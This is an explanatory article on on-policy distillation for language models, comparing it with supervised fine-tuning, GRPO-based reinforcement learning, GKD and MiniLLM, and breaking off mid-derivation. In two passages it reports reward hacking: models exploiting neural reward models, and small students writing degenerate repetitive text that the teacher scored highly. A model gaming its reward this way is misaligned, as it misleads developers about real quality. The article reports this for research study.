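# On-policy distillation as a hybrid of teacher supervision and reinforcement learning

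## What are the two methods that on-policy distillation combines?

On-policy distillation trains a language model, called the student, on text that the student has written itself, while a second model, called the teacher, grades every token of that text. The teacher's weights stay fixed, and it is usually larger than the student or better at the task. Developers use the method in post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text in general, to teach it skills such as following instructions or solving mathematics problems step by step.

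On-policy distillation combines distillation and reinforcement learning. In distillation, a student model imitates a teacher and gets detailed feedback, but on text the student might never have written. In reinforcement learning, a model makes its own attempts and gets a reward for the good ones. This feedback applies to the model's actual behaviour, but there is very little of it, often a single right-or-wrong mark for thousands of tokens. In on-policy distillation, the student makes its own attempts, as in reinforcement learning, and the teacher gives feedback on each token, as in distillation.

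### Tokens, prefixes and rollouts

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it reads the prefix, which is the prompt plus all the tokens written so far, and computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p(i) = \frac{\exp(z_i/\gamma)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\gamma)}$$

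Here $\gamma$ is the temperature. With three tokens, logits of 2, 1 and 0, and a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Halving the temperature raises the first to about 0.87, so lower temperatures make the output more predictable. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the prefix and repeats the step until the model produces a stop signal.

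A rollout is one complete or partial output that the student produces in this way during training. Each token becomes part of the next prefix, so an early mistake changes the context for every later token.

A model can also take an answer it did not write and compute, in a single pass, the probability it would have assigned to each token given the preceding ones. A large teacher can therefore grade a student's text in far less time than it would need to generate a text of the same length.

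### Learning from a teacher's text

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model, the student, to predict the tokens of a given text. The loss at each position is $-\log p_S(y_t \mid \text{prefix})$, where $p_S$ is the student's probability and $y_t$ is the token that comes next in the text. The loss is large where the student assigned that token a low probability, so those positions change the weights most. When the text is reasoning written out by a teacher, the method is called trace SFT or off-policy distillation. In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is the model that acts, and "off-policy" means that a different model produced the data.

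The best-known example of training a student on a teacher's outputs comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI. The company's researchers generated 800,000 samples with their reasoning model R1 and fine-tuned smaller open models of the Qwen and Llama families on them, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen student then solved 72.6% of problems on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest for school students. The team also trained a Qwen model of the same size with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no teacher, and it solved 47.0%. That is a strong result for imitation, though the comparison leaves out the cost of producing R1.

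Trace SFT uses only the token that the teacher happened to write. The teacher's full probabilities hold more. If a sentence could continue with "big" or "large", a single written example shows one of the two, while the probabilities show both and how close they were. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean proposed training on such "soft targets" in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), for models in general. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, carried the idea over to machine translation and set two versions side by side. In the word-level version the student goes through existing reference translations and matches the teacher's whole distribution at every word:

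$$-\sum_{k} q(k \mid \text{prefix}) \, \log p_S(k \mid \text{prefix})$$

with $q$ for the teacher's probabilities and the sum running over the vocabulary. In the sequence-level version the teacher translates the training sentences itself, by beam search (a procedure that keeps several promising partial outputs and returns the best complete one), and the student trains on those translations as if they were the reference. Trace SFT is a direct descendant of the sequence-level version, with sampled reasoning in place of translations. On English to German the sequence-level student did better than the word-level one; on Thai to English the two came out about even. This is a little surprising, since by Kim and Rush's own measurement the teacher's top translation carried on average only 1.3% of its total probability for the German–English pair.

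Training on sampled traces has, in principle, the same objective as training on soft targets, but it is noisier. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the American AI company Thinking Machines, explains that if the teacher draws its tokens at random from $q$, the fine-tuning loss averaged over many draws equals the sum above. This equivalence requires unfiltered samples, so it holds only roughly for real trace datasets such as DeepSeek-AI's curated set of 800,000.

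All of these methods train the student on prefixes from the teacher or a fixed dataset. The student learns how to continue from a competent opening, but at test time it has to continue from its own output. This mismatch, called exposure bias, remains however detailed the targets are.

### Learning from checked answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains the student on its own attempts. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for post-training. Earlier methods used a second neural network, the reward model, to estimate how good an answer was. *Tulu 3* replaced it with a verification function, a program that compares the final answer with the known solution or tests whether the output obeys the instruction. DeepSeek-AI made the same choice because its researchers had seen models learn to exploit neural reward models during long training runs, earning high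 scores without giving better answers. A program that compares numbers is harder to fool, but the method only works for tasks where such a program exists.

The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek-AI introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). *DeepSeekMath* still used a learned reward model, and *Tulu 3* used an older algorithm, PPO. *DeepSeek-R1* paired GRPO with a checker, which is now standard. One training step runs as follows.

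1. The student writes a group of answers to the same question. For R1-Zero, the version of R1 that DeepSeek-AI trained by reinforcement learning alone, the group had 16 answers.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward $r_i$. In the plainest version, which *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes out, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek-AI added a second reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format.
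3. Each answer gets an advantage, its distance from the group's average in units of the group's standard deviation: $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean})/\text{std}$.
4. The update raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. When correct answers are rare, each one counts for more than a wrong one. If all 16 answers are wrong, or all 16 are right, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the student learns nothing from the question.

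Two safeguards keep the updates small. With $\rho_t$ for the ratio between a token's probability under the current weights and under the weights that wrote it, the quantity to maximise at each token is

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big)$$

so that once the probability has moved far enough in the right direction, moving it further earns nothing. A separate penalty holds the student near a reference copy of itself. What GRPO saves, compared with PPO, is the value network, a further model of about the student's size that has to predict from a half-finished answer how much reward is still to come. The group average does that job instead.

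Reinforcement learning of this kind works, at least on large models. R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024 without seeing any worked solutions during that training. But the feedback doesn't separate good steps from bad ones, because the advantage $A_i$ is the same for every token of an answer. R1-Zero's answers could run to 32,768 tokens in the first part of training. If an answer's only mistake is an arithmetic slip in the last line, training makes all its correct steps less likely along with the slip. Over many samples, the correct steps also appear in correct answers and the effects average out, which is one reason the method needs so many samples.

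### The two methods in one table

Two questions separate these methods: who wrote the text, and how much feedback the text receives.

| | Feedback on every token | One score for the whole output |
|---|---|---|
| **Teacher's text, or other fixed text** | Trace SFT; sequence-level distillation; distillation on the teacher's full probabilities | No standard method; filtering teacher traces by their final answers comes closest |
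| **Student's text** | On-policy distillation | RLVR, for example with GRPO |

Thinking Machines' post illustrates the same division with chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing games and being told only who won. Off-policy distillation is like watching a grandmaster play from positions a beginner will rarely reach. On-policy distillation is like having a coach grade each of the beginner's own moves.

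The rows are less distinct than the table suggests because the student changes during training. Text it wrote a thousand updates ago does not quite match what it would write now. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) reserves the strict sense of "on-policy" for prefixes from the current student and counts those from earlier versions as off-policy. It adds that rescoring an old rollout updates the feedback, but the prefixes still come from an earlier version of the student.

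### Forward and reverse KL

Grading every token requires some measure of how far the student's probabilities lie from the teacher's. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL for short, and it comes in two directions. With $q$ for the teacher and $p$ for the student at a given prefix:

$$\text{forward KL} = \sum_k q(k) \log \frac{q(k)}{p(k)} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse KL} = \sum_k p(k) \log \frac{p(k)}{q(k)}$$

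Forward KL and reverse KL are both zero when the teacher's and student's distributions agree and positive otherwise. Forward KL is an average weighted by the teacher's probabilities, so it is large when the teacher often uses a token to which the student gives almost no probability. Reverse KL is weighted by the student's probabilities, so it is large when the student keeps producing tokens to which the teacher gives little probability.

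For example, a teacher might give three tokens the probabilities 0.495, 0.01 and 0.495, so the first and third are good continuations and the second is bad. One student puts almost all its probability on the first token, while another gives all three equal probability.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0.495 | – | – |
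| Narrow student | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Uniform student | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.36 | 0.91 |

For the narrow student, the forward KL in natural logarithms is 0.495 × log(0.495/0.98) + 0.01 × log(0.01/0.01) + 0.495 × log(0.495/0.01), or −0.34 + 0 + 1.93. Nearly all of the penalty comes from the third token, to which the student gives a probability of only 0.01. The reverse KL weights that token by the same 0.01, so it contributes little. The uniform student has a lower forward KL because it covers both good tokens, even though it produces the bad one a third of the time. Forward KL is therefore lower for the uniform student, while reverse KL is lower for the narrow one.

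The choice between forward and reverse KL matters because the student is usually smaller than the teacher and can't copy it exactly. If it could, both measures would reach zero at the same point. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, warn that forward KL can lead a weak student to give weight to tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability, which produces poor text, while reverse KL avoids this but makes outputs less varied.

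The direction of the KL divergence and the source of the prefixes are separate choices. Either direction can be used on text from the teacher or the student if the full probabilities are available. Still, each direction pairs naturally with one source. The soft-target loss in Kim and Rush's word-level method differs from forward KL only by a quantity that depends on the teacher alone, so minimising one minimises the other. Trace SFT therefore minimises forward KL as estimated from the teacher's samples. Estimating reverse KL from samples requires the student's own samples, which on-policy distillation already has. It scores each token the student wrote as the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. The average of this score over the student's choices at that prefix is the negative reverse KL.

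### Pass@k

Whether a student is broad or narrow also shows at the level of whole answers, and there the standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a problem is correct. If the samples are independent and each is right with probability $p$, all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, which gives

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A problem that a model solves one time in twenty has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@64 of about 96%. A benchmark score is the average over its problems, so it doesn't show how the model's successes are spread across them. A model that solves every problem half the time has a pass@1 of 50%, and so does a model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. At $k = 64$, the first model scores almost 100% and the second still scores 50%.

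Real models lie in between. R1's pass@1 on AIME 2024 was 79.8% and its pass@64 was 90.0%. If every problem had been equally hard for R1, 64 attempts would have raised its score to almost 100%, so it likely had little or no chance of solving about a tenth of the problems. Pass@k at large $k$ measures coverage, the share of problems that a model can solve given enough tries.

### A short lineage

The idea of having an expert correct a learner's own behaviour predates modern language models. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained controllers for video games, including a kart-racing game. A controller trained only on an expert's driving has no examples of what to do at the edge of the road, so its errors compound once it drifts there. Their algorithm, DAgger, lets the learner drive, records what the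 expert would have done in each situation, adds those labels to the dataset and retrains. By Song and Zheng's strict standard, DAgger is only partly on-policy because it keeps all the old data. Its expert also supplies only one action per situation, whereas a language-model teacher supplies a probability for every token.

ImitKD (2020) brought the approach to text generation. According to Agarwal and colleagues, it drew training sequences partly from the student and partly from a fixed dataset, used only forward KL, and never trained on the student's text alone. In 2023, Agarwal and colleagues proposed generalized knowledge distillation (GKD), which allows different shares of student-written text and different divergences. MiniLLM, proposed by Gu and colleagues the same year, minimises reverse KL over whole sequences using reinforcement learning techniques. In 2025, the Qwen team used on-policy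 distillation for its Qwen3 models. According to figures reproduced by Thinking Machines, the team reported a higher AIME 2024 score than with reinforcement learning, using about a tenth of the GPU hours.

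## How does generalized knowledge distillation work?

Generalized knowledge distillation (GKD) has two main settings. The first is the divergence used to compare the teacher's and student's probabilities, and the second is the student data fraction, λ, the share of training batches that the student generates. Agarwal and colleagues tested many combinations of the two.

### The algorithm

GKD needs a teacher model, a student model, and a dataset of prompts paired with outputs written by people or generated by the teacher.

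1. Draw a random number $u$ between 0 and 1.
2. If $u \le \lambda$, take a batch of prompts and have the student write an output for each one, at a temperature of 1 to keep the outputs varied. Otherwise, take a batch of prompts together with their outputs from the dataset.
3. Run both models over every output. At each position, compute the divergence between the teacher's and the student's probabilities for the next token.
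4. Average the divergence over the tokens of each output, then over the outputs in the batch.
5. Change the student's weights by a small step that lowers this average.

The random draw applies to a whole batch, so with λ = 0.25 about one batch in four is entirely student-written. Averaging over length in step 4 keeps a 300-token answer from counting ten times as much as a 30-token one.

In symbols, with $q$ for the teacher, $p$ for the student and $L$ for the length of an output $y$ to a prompt $x$, the divergence for one output is

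$$D(q \,\|\, p)(y|x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{n=1}^{L} D\big(q(\cdot \mid y_{<n}, x)\ \|\ p(\cdot \mid y_{<n}, x)\big)$$

where $y_{<n}$ stands for the tokens before position $n$. The GKD loss is a weighted sum of two averages of this quantity, one over the dataset and one over the student's own outputs:

$$L_{\text{GKD}} = (1-\lambda)\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{data}}\big[D(q\|p)(y|x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{data}}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot|x)}\big[D(q\|p)(y|x)\big]$$

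Setting λ = 0 and choosing forward KL gives ordinary distillation on fixed text, the word-level method of Kim and Rush. Setting λ = 1 gives pure on-policy distillation, which doesn't use the outputs in the dataset and so needs only a list of prompts. Agarwal and colleagues also treat two earlier methods, ImitKD and f-distill, as cases of the framework with λ at about 0.5. ImitKD uses forward KL, and f-distill uses a divergence based on the absolute differences between the teacher's and student's probabilities.

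### Why no gradient passes through the sampling step

The student's weights affect the second half of the loss in two ways. They determine the student's predictions at each prefix, and they also determine which prefixes the student produces. For a single prompt, the loss at λ = 1 is the sum over all possible outputs of $p(y)\,D(y)$, and the product rule splits its gradient in two:

$$\nabla \sum_y p(y)\, D(y) = \sum_y p(y)\, \nabla D(y) \;+\; \sum_y D(y)\, \nabla p(y)$$

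The first term improves the student's predictions on the texts it currently generates. The second makes the student less likely to generate texts on which it disagrees with the teacher. GKD uses only the first term and treats the sampled texts as a fixed dataset, although it samples new texts at every step.

Suppose a student begins its answer with opening A 90% of the time and with opening B otherwise, and that the average divergence over the rest of the answer is 2.0 after A and 0.1 after B. The expected divergence is then 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.81. If the student swapped the two frequencies, the expected divergence would fall to 0.29 without any prediction getting better. The swap can be useful if A leads to confused answers, but B might also be a repeating phrase that both models predict easily. The second term rewards the swap in either case. In GKD, the choice between A and B depends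 only on the probabilities the teacher assigns to them at that position.

Agarwal and colleagues say they leave out the second term because this makes training more stable and requires less computation. The result is no longer the exact gradient of the loss. Zucchet and Linderman (2026) explain in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* that the omission biases the gradient but greatly reduces its variance, or how much it fluctuates from batch to batch.

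Training on the student's own text also requires a student that can already write reasonably well. If it produces gibberish, the teacher's next-token probabilities carry little information about the task. Agarwal and colleagues therefore started from students that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning, and they compare this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which usually begins the same way. The student generates better text to train on as it improves.

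### The generalized Jensen–Shannon divergence

Neither forward nor reverse KL has an upper limit. The generalized Jensen–Shannon divergence, written JSD(β), has one, because it works by comparing each model with a mixture of the two instead of with the other model:

$$m = \beta q + (1-\beta)p, \qquad \text{JSD}(\beta) = \beta\, \text{KL}(q \,\|\, m) + (1-\beta)\, \text{KL}(p \,\|\, m)$$

β lies between 0 and 1. The mixture's probability is at least β times the teacher's, so the ratio $q/m$ in the first KL can never exceed $1/\beta$, and the same reasoning limits the student's term. With β = 0.5, the divergence stays below log 2, or about 0.69.

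When β is close to 0, the mixture is almost identical to the student, so comparing the teacher with the mixture is almost the same as comparing it with the student, which is forward KL. When β is close to 1, the mixture is almost identical to the teacher, so the loss mainly compares the student with the teacher, which is reverse KL. The loss shrinks to zero at both ends, so the exact limits require rescaling. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) states that JSD(β)/β tends to forward KL as β goes to 0, and JSD(β)/(1 − β) tends to reverse KL as β goes to 1. A constant factor in the loss only acts like a different learning rate, so practitioners often write "β = 0" for forward KL and "β = 1" for reverse KL, even though the formula gives zero at both points.

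The teacher from the previous section gave three tokens the probabilities 0.495, 0.01 and 0.495. One student put almost all of its probability on the first token, and another gave all three the same probability.

| | Narrow student | Uniform student | Ratio, narrow to uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 1.59 | 0.36 | 4.5 |
| JSD(0.1) | 0.103 | 0.033 | 3.1 |
| JSD(0.5) | 0.191 | 0.112 | 1.7 |
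| JSD(0.9) | 0.058 | 0.061 | 0.95 |
| Reverse KL | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.70 |

The rows are on different scales, so only the ratios are comparable. Forward KL penalises the narrow student about 4.5 times as heavily as the uniform one. The preference for the uniform student weakens as β rises and has slightly reversed at β = 0.9. In this example, the symmetric version, β = 0.5, still favours the student that covers both good tokens.

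### Experiments with T5 models

Agarwal and colleagues tested GKD on T5, a family of open text-to-text models from Google. The students had 77 million, 250 million and 800 million parameters, and the teacher had about 3 billion. These models are very small by present standards, and the tasks are older. For XSum, the models wrote short summaries of news articles, scored by ROUGE-2, which measures the overlap in word pairs with a human summary. WMT14 is English-to-German translation, scored by BLEU, which measures similarity to reference translations. GSM8K consists of school arithmetic word problems, which the models answered with written-out reasoning. The teacher and students were fine-tuned on the task before distillation, and the baseline methods started from the same students.

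| Task | Teacher's score | Student's score before distillation | GKD's gain divided by the baselines' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum (ROUGE-2) | 22 | 13.4 (77M), 17.9 (250M), 19.6 (800M) | 2.1 |
| WMT14 (BLEU) | 28 | 25.6 (77M), 27.0 (250M) | 1.7 |
| GSM8K (accuracy) | 27.9% | 4.6% (77M), 10.2% (250M) | 1.9 |

The last column compares GKD's improvement with that of the baselines, word-level and sequence-level distillation on fixed text, averaged over the student sizes. A ratio of 2.1 means that GKD raised a student's score by 2.1 points for every point the baselines did. The translation result is less dramatic than it sounds because the 250-million-parameter student started only about one BLEU point below its teacher.

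The results with little data are perhaps more impressive. On XSum, the 77-million-parameter student trained on-policy with 5% of the articles and no human summaries did better than students trained by word-level distillation or ImitKD on the full dataset with summaries. With GKD, the smallest student also outscored PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, but the student had been trained specifically for summarisation, while PaLM was given only a few examples in its prompt.

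These experiments each trained a student for one task. To test something closer to a general assistant, Agarwal and colleagues used FLAN2021, which has 5.36 million instruction examples covering 62 tasks. They evaluated the student on two benchmarks that were not in the training data: MMLU, with exam questions from 57 subjects, and BBH, with 23 difficult reasoning and language tasks. The teacher scored 52.4% on MMLU and 41% on BBH, and the student started at 35.6% and 31.25%. They reported that GKD raised the student's scores by 1 percentage point on MMLU and 2 on BBH, which is small next to the gap between the models. They left sequence-level distillation out of this comparison because having the teacher write that much text would have taken too much compute.

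### Which divergence worked best

The best divergence depended on the task and on how the student chose its tokens at test time.

| Task | How the student wrote its test answers | Best results with student-written training text |
|---|---|---|
| XSum | Random sampling at temperature 1 | Reverse KL and JSD(0.9); forward KL did poorly |
| XSum | Always the most probable token | Little difference |
| WMT14 | Beam search | JSD, especially JSD(0.1), ahead of both KLs |
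| GSM8K | Always the most probable token | Forward KL, with reverse KL also strong |
| FLAN, tested on MMLU and BBH | Always the most probable token | Reverse KL, well ahead of forward KL |

The headline ratios came from forward KL on XSum and GSM8K and from JSD(0.1) on translation. So GKD's advantage over the baselines in these experiments did not depend on reverse KL, the divergence people now often associate with on-policy distillation.

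On XSum, Agarwal and colleagues also varied the sampling temperature and measured diversity with Self-BLEU, which scores how similar a model's outputs are to one another. At high temperature, divergences nearer to reverse KL gave better but less varied summaries. At lower temperatures, the differences in quality shrank and all the students' outputs became less varied. The reason is fairly clear from the three-token example, where the uniform student picks the bad token a third of the time when tokens are sampled at random. Spreading probability too widely does much less harm when the software always takes the top token, as long as that token is good.

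The two XSum rows also differ in the teacher's temperature during training, which was 0.1 for the tests with random sampling and 1 for the others. At a temperature of 0.1, the logits 2, 1 and 0 give the first token a probability above 0.9999, compared with 0.67 at a temperature of 1. The students in the first row therefore learned from a teacher with almost no variety in its output, which could explain some of the difference between the rows.

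Agarwal and colleagues speculate that, in instruction tuning, reverse KL keeps the student focused on the main intent of an instruction rather than less relevant details. The translation results fit a more general explanation, that the choice of divergence matters less when the student is closer to the teacher. JSD's lead over forward and reverse KL shrank when the student was larger, and Zucchet and Linderman show mathematically that the two KLs produce nearly the same gradient on the same text when the student's probabilities are already close to the teacher's.

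### MiniLLM's sequence-level alternative

Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *MiniLLM*, took the opposite decision about the sampling step. They minimise reverse KL between the models' probabilities for whole responses, and they keep the part of the gradient that GKD leaves out. Each token's update then depends on everything that follows it:

$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{L} \log \frac{q(y_{t'} \mid y_{<t'}, x)}{p(y_{t'} \mid y_{<t'}, x)}$$

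Each term is the sampled-token score, the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. If a three-token answer has scores of −0.1, −0.2 and −3.0, the first token gets their sum, −3.3, although its own score is only −0.1. This is right if the first token led to the third token's low score, but if the third token was an unrelated mistake, its −3.0 is noise. An answer of several hundred tokens has a lot of this noise.

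Gu and colleagues ran into three problems and added a fix for each. To reduce the noise, they compute the score at the current position exactly, by summing over the whole vocabulary, and use samples only for later positions. Small students also engaged in reward hacking by producing degenerate texts, such as repeated phrases, that scored highly under the teacher. To counter this, they draw each training token from a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% student and reweight the updates to correct for the difference. Finally, a sampled token's score is negative on average, because its mean is minus the reverse KL, so longer answers get lower totals and the student learns to write very short ones. They remove this incentive by dividing the sum of later scores by the number of tokens in it.

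They then removed the remedies one at a time, with a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 student and a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 teacher. The task was to follow instructions from Dolly, a dataset of 15,000 human-written examples. Rouge-L measures how much a model's response overlaps with the human one.

| Version | Rouge-L on the Dolly test set |
|---|---|
| Full MiniLLM | 24.6 |
| Without the exact score at the current position | 23.7 |
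| Without mixing in the teacher | 20.4 |
| Without dividing by length | 14.7 |
| Plain supervised fine-tuning, for comparison | 23.3 |

Without the second or third remedy, the student performed worse than one trained only on the human responses. The reverse KL fell in those runs too, so the student was improving on the objective while producing short, repetitive or meaningless text.

With all three in place, MiniLLM worked well on larger models than GKD's. GPT-4 rated a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA student's answers on Dolly at 76.4, compared with 73.7 for word-level distillation and 79.0 for its 13-billion-parameter teacher. Gu and colleagues also report almost no loss of diversity, but they measured the proportion of distinct four-word sequences in the outputs, which doesn't show whether a model gives different answers when asked the same question several times. They argue that one correct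 answer is enough for many applications. That may be fair for a chatbot, but it is less convincing for a student model trained on mathematics, if its developers care about pass@k.

Agarwal and colleagues argue that GKD is simpler and more stable than MiniLLM because it stays close to supervised training, and more general because it works with any divergence. They did not use MiniLLM as a baseline, so the evidence for the stability claim is mostly that MiniLLM needed remedies. The ablation above supports this claim quite strongly.

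Ignoring later consequences does have a theoretical drawback. Song and Zheng describe a constructed case in which a token-by-token update gives no credit to an early decision whose effects appear only later. They also describe γOPD, a 2026 method that discounts later scores by an adjustable amount, from ignoring them entirely to counting them in full, as MiniLLM does. In γOPD's experiments, counting them in full led to much larger gradients and a rapid loss of variety in the student's output, and an intermediate discount worked better.

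### What current practice has kept

GKD's treatment of sampling has become standard. Developers today rarely pass gradients through the sampling step, according to Zucchet and Linderman, who name MiniLLM as one of the exceptions. GKD is also close to supervised training in how it is implemented. Hugging Face's *Generalized Knowledge Distillation Trainer* describes the GKD program as a wrapper around the company's ordinary fine-tuning program, with the teacher as an extra input.

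The source of the text and the divergence are separate choices, but on-policy distillation usually uses reverse KL because deriving the method from whole sequences, as MiniLLM does, leads to both student-written text and reverse KL. To separate their effects, Zucchet and Linderman trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 student on mathematics problems with forward and reverse KL, each on student-written and on teacher-written text. They measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens. Reverse KL lowered the student's entropy and forward KL raised it, whichever model wrote the text. The source of the text had an effect two to three times smaller, with student-written text giving slightly higher entropy. They ran each combination only once, but the pattern held for teachers of three sizes. If a student loses variety during on-policy distillation, the divergence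 is therefore a likelier cause than the student-written text.

In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Jin, Min and colleagues found another weakness of reverse KL. Its training signal becomes unstable where the teacher spreads probability across many tokens, so they propose supplementing reverse KL. Song and Zheng describe DistiLLM-2, a method that uses a forward divergence on teacher-written responses and a reverse divergence on student-written ones.

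Recent evidence also supports the finding that the best divergence depends on the task. Much of it comes from self-distillation, where the teacher is a copy of the student with extra information, such as a worked solution, in its prompt. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), one model averaged 57.9 across four sets of contest mathematics problems with forward KL and 32.0 with reverse KL, while another averaged 65.8 with forward KL and 74.2 with reverse KL. *CRISP* (2026) trains a model to reason more briefly. With forward KL, its 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell to 0.4%, and every answer ran to the 30,000-token limit. With reverse KL, accuracy was 75.0%.

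Results from safety training are also inconsistent. *EOPSA* (2026) got its best results from forward KL, while *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) got them from reverse KL. On one benchmark in the latter, harmful requests succeeded against Qwen3-8B 10.0% of the time with reverse KL and 12.8% with forward KL. In *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026), a study of reasoning, reverse KL outperformed forward KL by only one or two percentage points. Differences this small could easily change with another model or learning rate, but the collapse in *CRISP* is hard to attribute to tuning.

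Developers have changed GKD most in how much of the teacher's distribution they use. GKD compares probabilities for the entire vocabulary at every position, which takes a lot of computation and data transfer when the teacher is large. Many current systems compare only the top $k$ tokens, or just the one that the student sampled. The single-token version uses the fewest resources, but as Song and Zheng point out, lowering the probability of a bad token doesn't indicate which token should replace it. In *EOPSA*'s experiments, the single-token score did reasonably well but worse than forward KL over the top 512 tokens. Top-$k$ methods also have to handle the probability outside the top $k$. They can rescale the top $k$ probabilities to add up to 1 or group the rest into one extra category, and Zucchet and Linderman found that this choice noticeably changes the student's entropy.

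Standard tools still support the full comparison. Hugging Face's post-training library, *TRL*, now includes a stable on-policy trainer that matches the teacher's whole next-token distribution with a JSD loss and processes it in chunks to save memory. The training library Swift keeps both GKD settings, λ and β, and sets each to 0.5 by default. This is a cautious choice for λ, since training only on student-written text usually worked better than training on a mixture in the original experiments.

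## In what sense is on-policy distillation reinforcement learning?

On-policy distillation with reverse KL can run in reinforcement learning code with almost no changes. Each token gets an advantage, as in GRPO, but the advantage comes from comparing the student's probabilities with the teacher's instead of from checking the answer. Minimising reverse KL to a teacher is also a special case of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. But distillation rewards only agreement with the teacher, and no step of the training tests whether an answer is right.

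### The training loop

Thinking Machines built its version of the method on the reinforcement learning script for Tinker, the company's training service. One step runs as follows.

1. The student writes rollouts for a batch of prompts. The software records the log-probability the student gave to each token, which reinforcement learning needs anyway.
2. The teacher reads each rollout in a single forward pass and returns its own log-probability for every token.
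3. The program subtracts the student's log-probability from the teacher's. The result is the sampled-token score, and it becomes the token's advantage: $a_t = \log q(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) - \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$.
4. The program updates the student's weights to increase $\rho_t a_t$, where $\rho_t$ is the same probability ratio as in GRPO.

Suppose the student wrote two tokens and gave each a probability of 0.6. The teacher gives the first 0.06, so its score is log(0.06/0.6), or about −2.30. The teacher gives the second 0.9, so its score is log(0.9/0.6), or about +0.41. The update makes the first token less likely and the second more likely, with almost six times as much weight on the first. GRPO would have given both tokens the same advantage.

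The teacher's scores don't depend on other answers to the same prompt, so the student needs only one attempt at each. In *Learning beyond Teacher*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sampled eight answers per prompt for GRPO and one for distillation. The teacher can also score an answer before the student finishes it, so developers can train on short or partial rollouts.

Many reinforcement learning programs already contain most of the code needed for on-policy distillation, because their penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model compares log-probabilities in the same way. Thinking Machines points out that replacing the reference copy with the teacher can be a one-line change.

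Unlike ordinary rewards, teacher scores have an upper limit but no lower one. The teacher's probability can't exceed 1, so a token to which the student gave a probability of 0.6 can score at most +0.51. If the teacher's probability is close to zero, the score can be very negative. Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing On-Policy Distillation for MLLM Reasoning with Global Normalization*, used these scores in a trainer for GSPO, a relative of GRPO, with students that reason about images as well as text. About 15 steps into training, the gradient suddenly became very large, which they attribute to a few tokens with very negative scores.

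The remedy is to subtract the batch's average score from each score and divide by the batch's standard deviation. Extreme scores raise the standard deviation, which shrinks the whole update. The spike disappeared, and a 4-billion-parameter student's average over seven benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 54.5, compared with 52.5 for GSPO with a checker. Gains over plain distillation were 0.4 to 0.8 points across the three student sizes, so the smoother training is better established than the higher accuracy.

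### The gradient of whole-sequence reverse KL

The loop above scores each token separately. If the aim is to minimise reverse KL between the two models' probabilities for complete outputs, the gradient has more in it. For a single prompt, the objective is

$$J = \sum_y p(y)\,\big[\log p(y) - \log q(y)\big]$$

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. The product rule gives

$$\nabla J = \sum_y \nabla p(y)\,\big[\log p(y) - \log q(y)\big] + \sum_y p(y)\,\nabla \log p(y)$$

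Since $p(y)\,\nabla \log p(y)$ equals $\nabla p(y)$, the sum on the right adds up the changes in the probabilities of all outputs. Probabilities always total 1, so these changes cancel and the sum is zero. The same substitution turns the remaining sum into an average over outputs that the student writes:

$$-\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\Big[\big(\log q(y) - \log p(y)\big)\,\nabla \log p(y)\Big]$$

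The log-probability of an output is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. With $s_t = \nabla \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$ for the change in weights that makes token $t$ more likely, this becomes

$$-\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\sum_{t'} a_{t'}\, s_t\Big]$$

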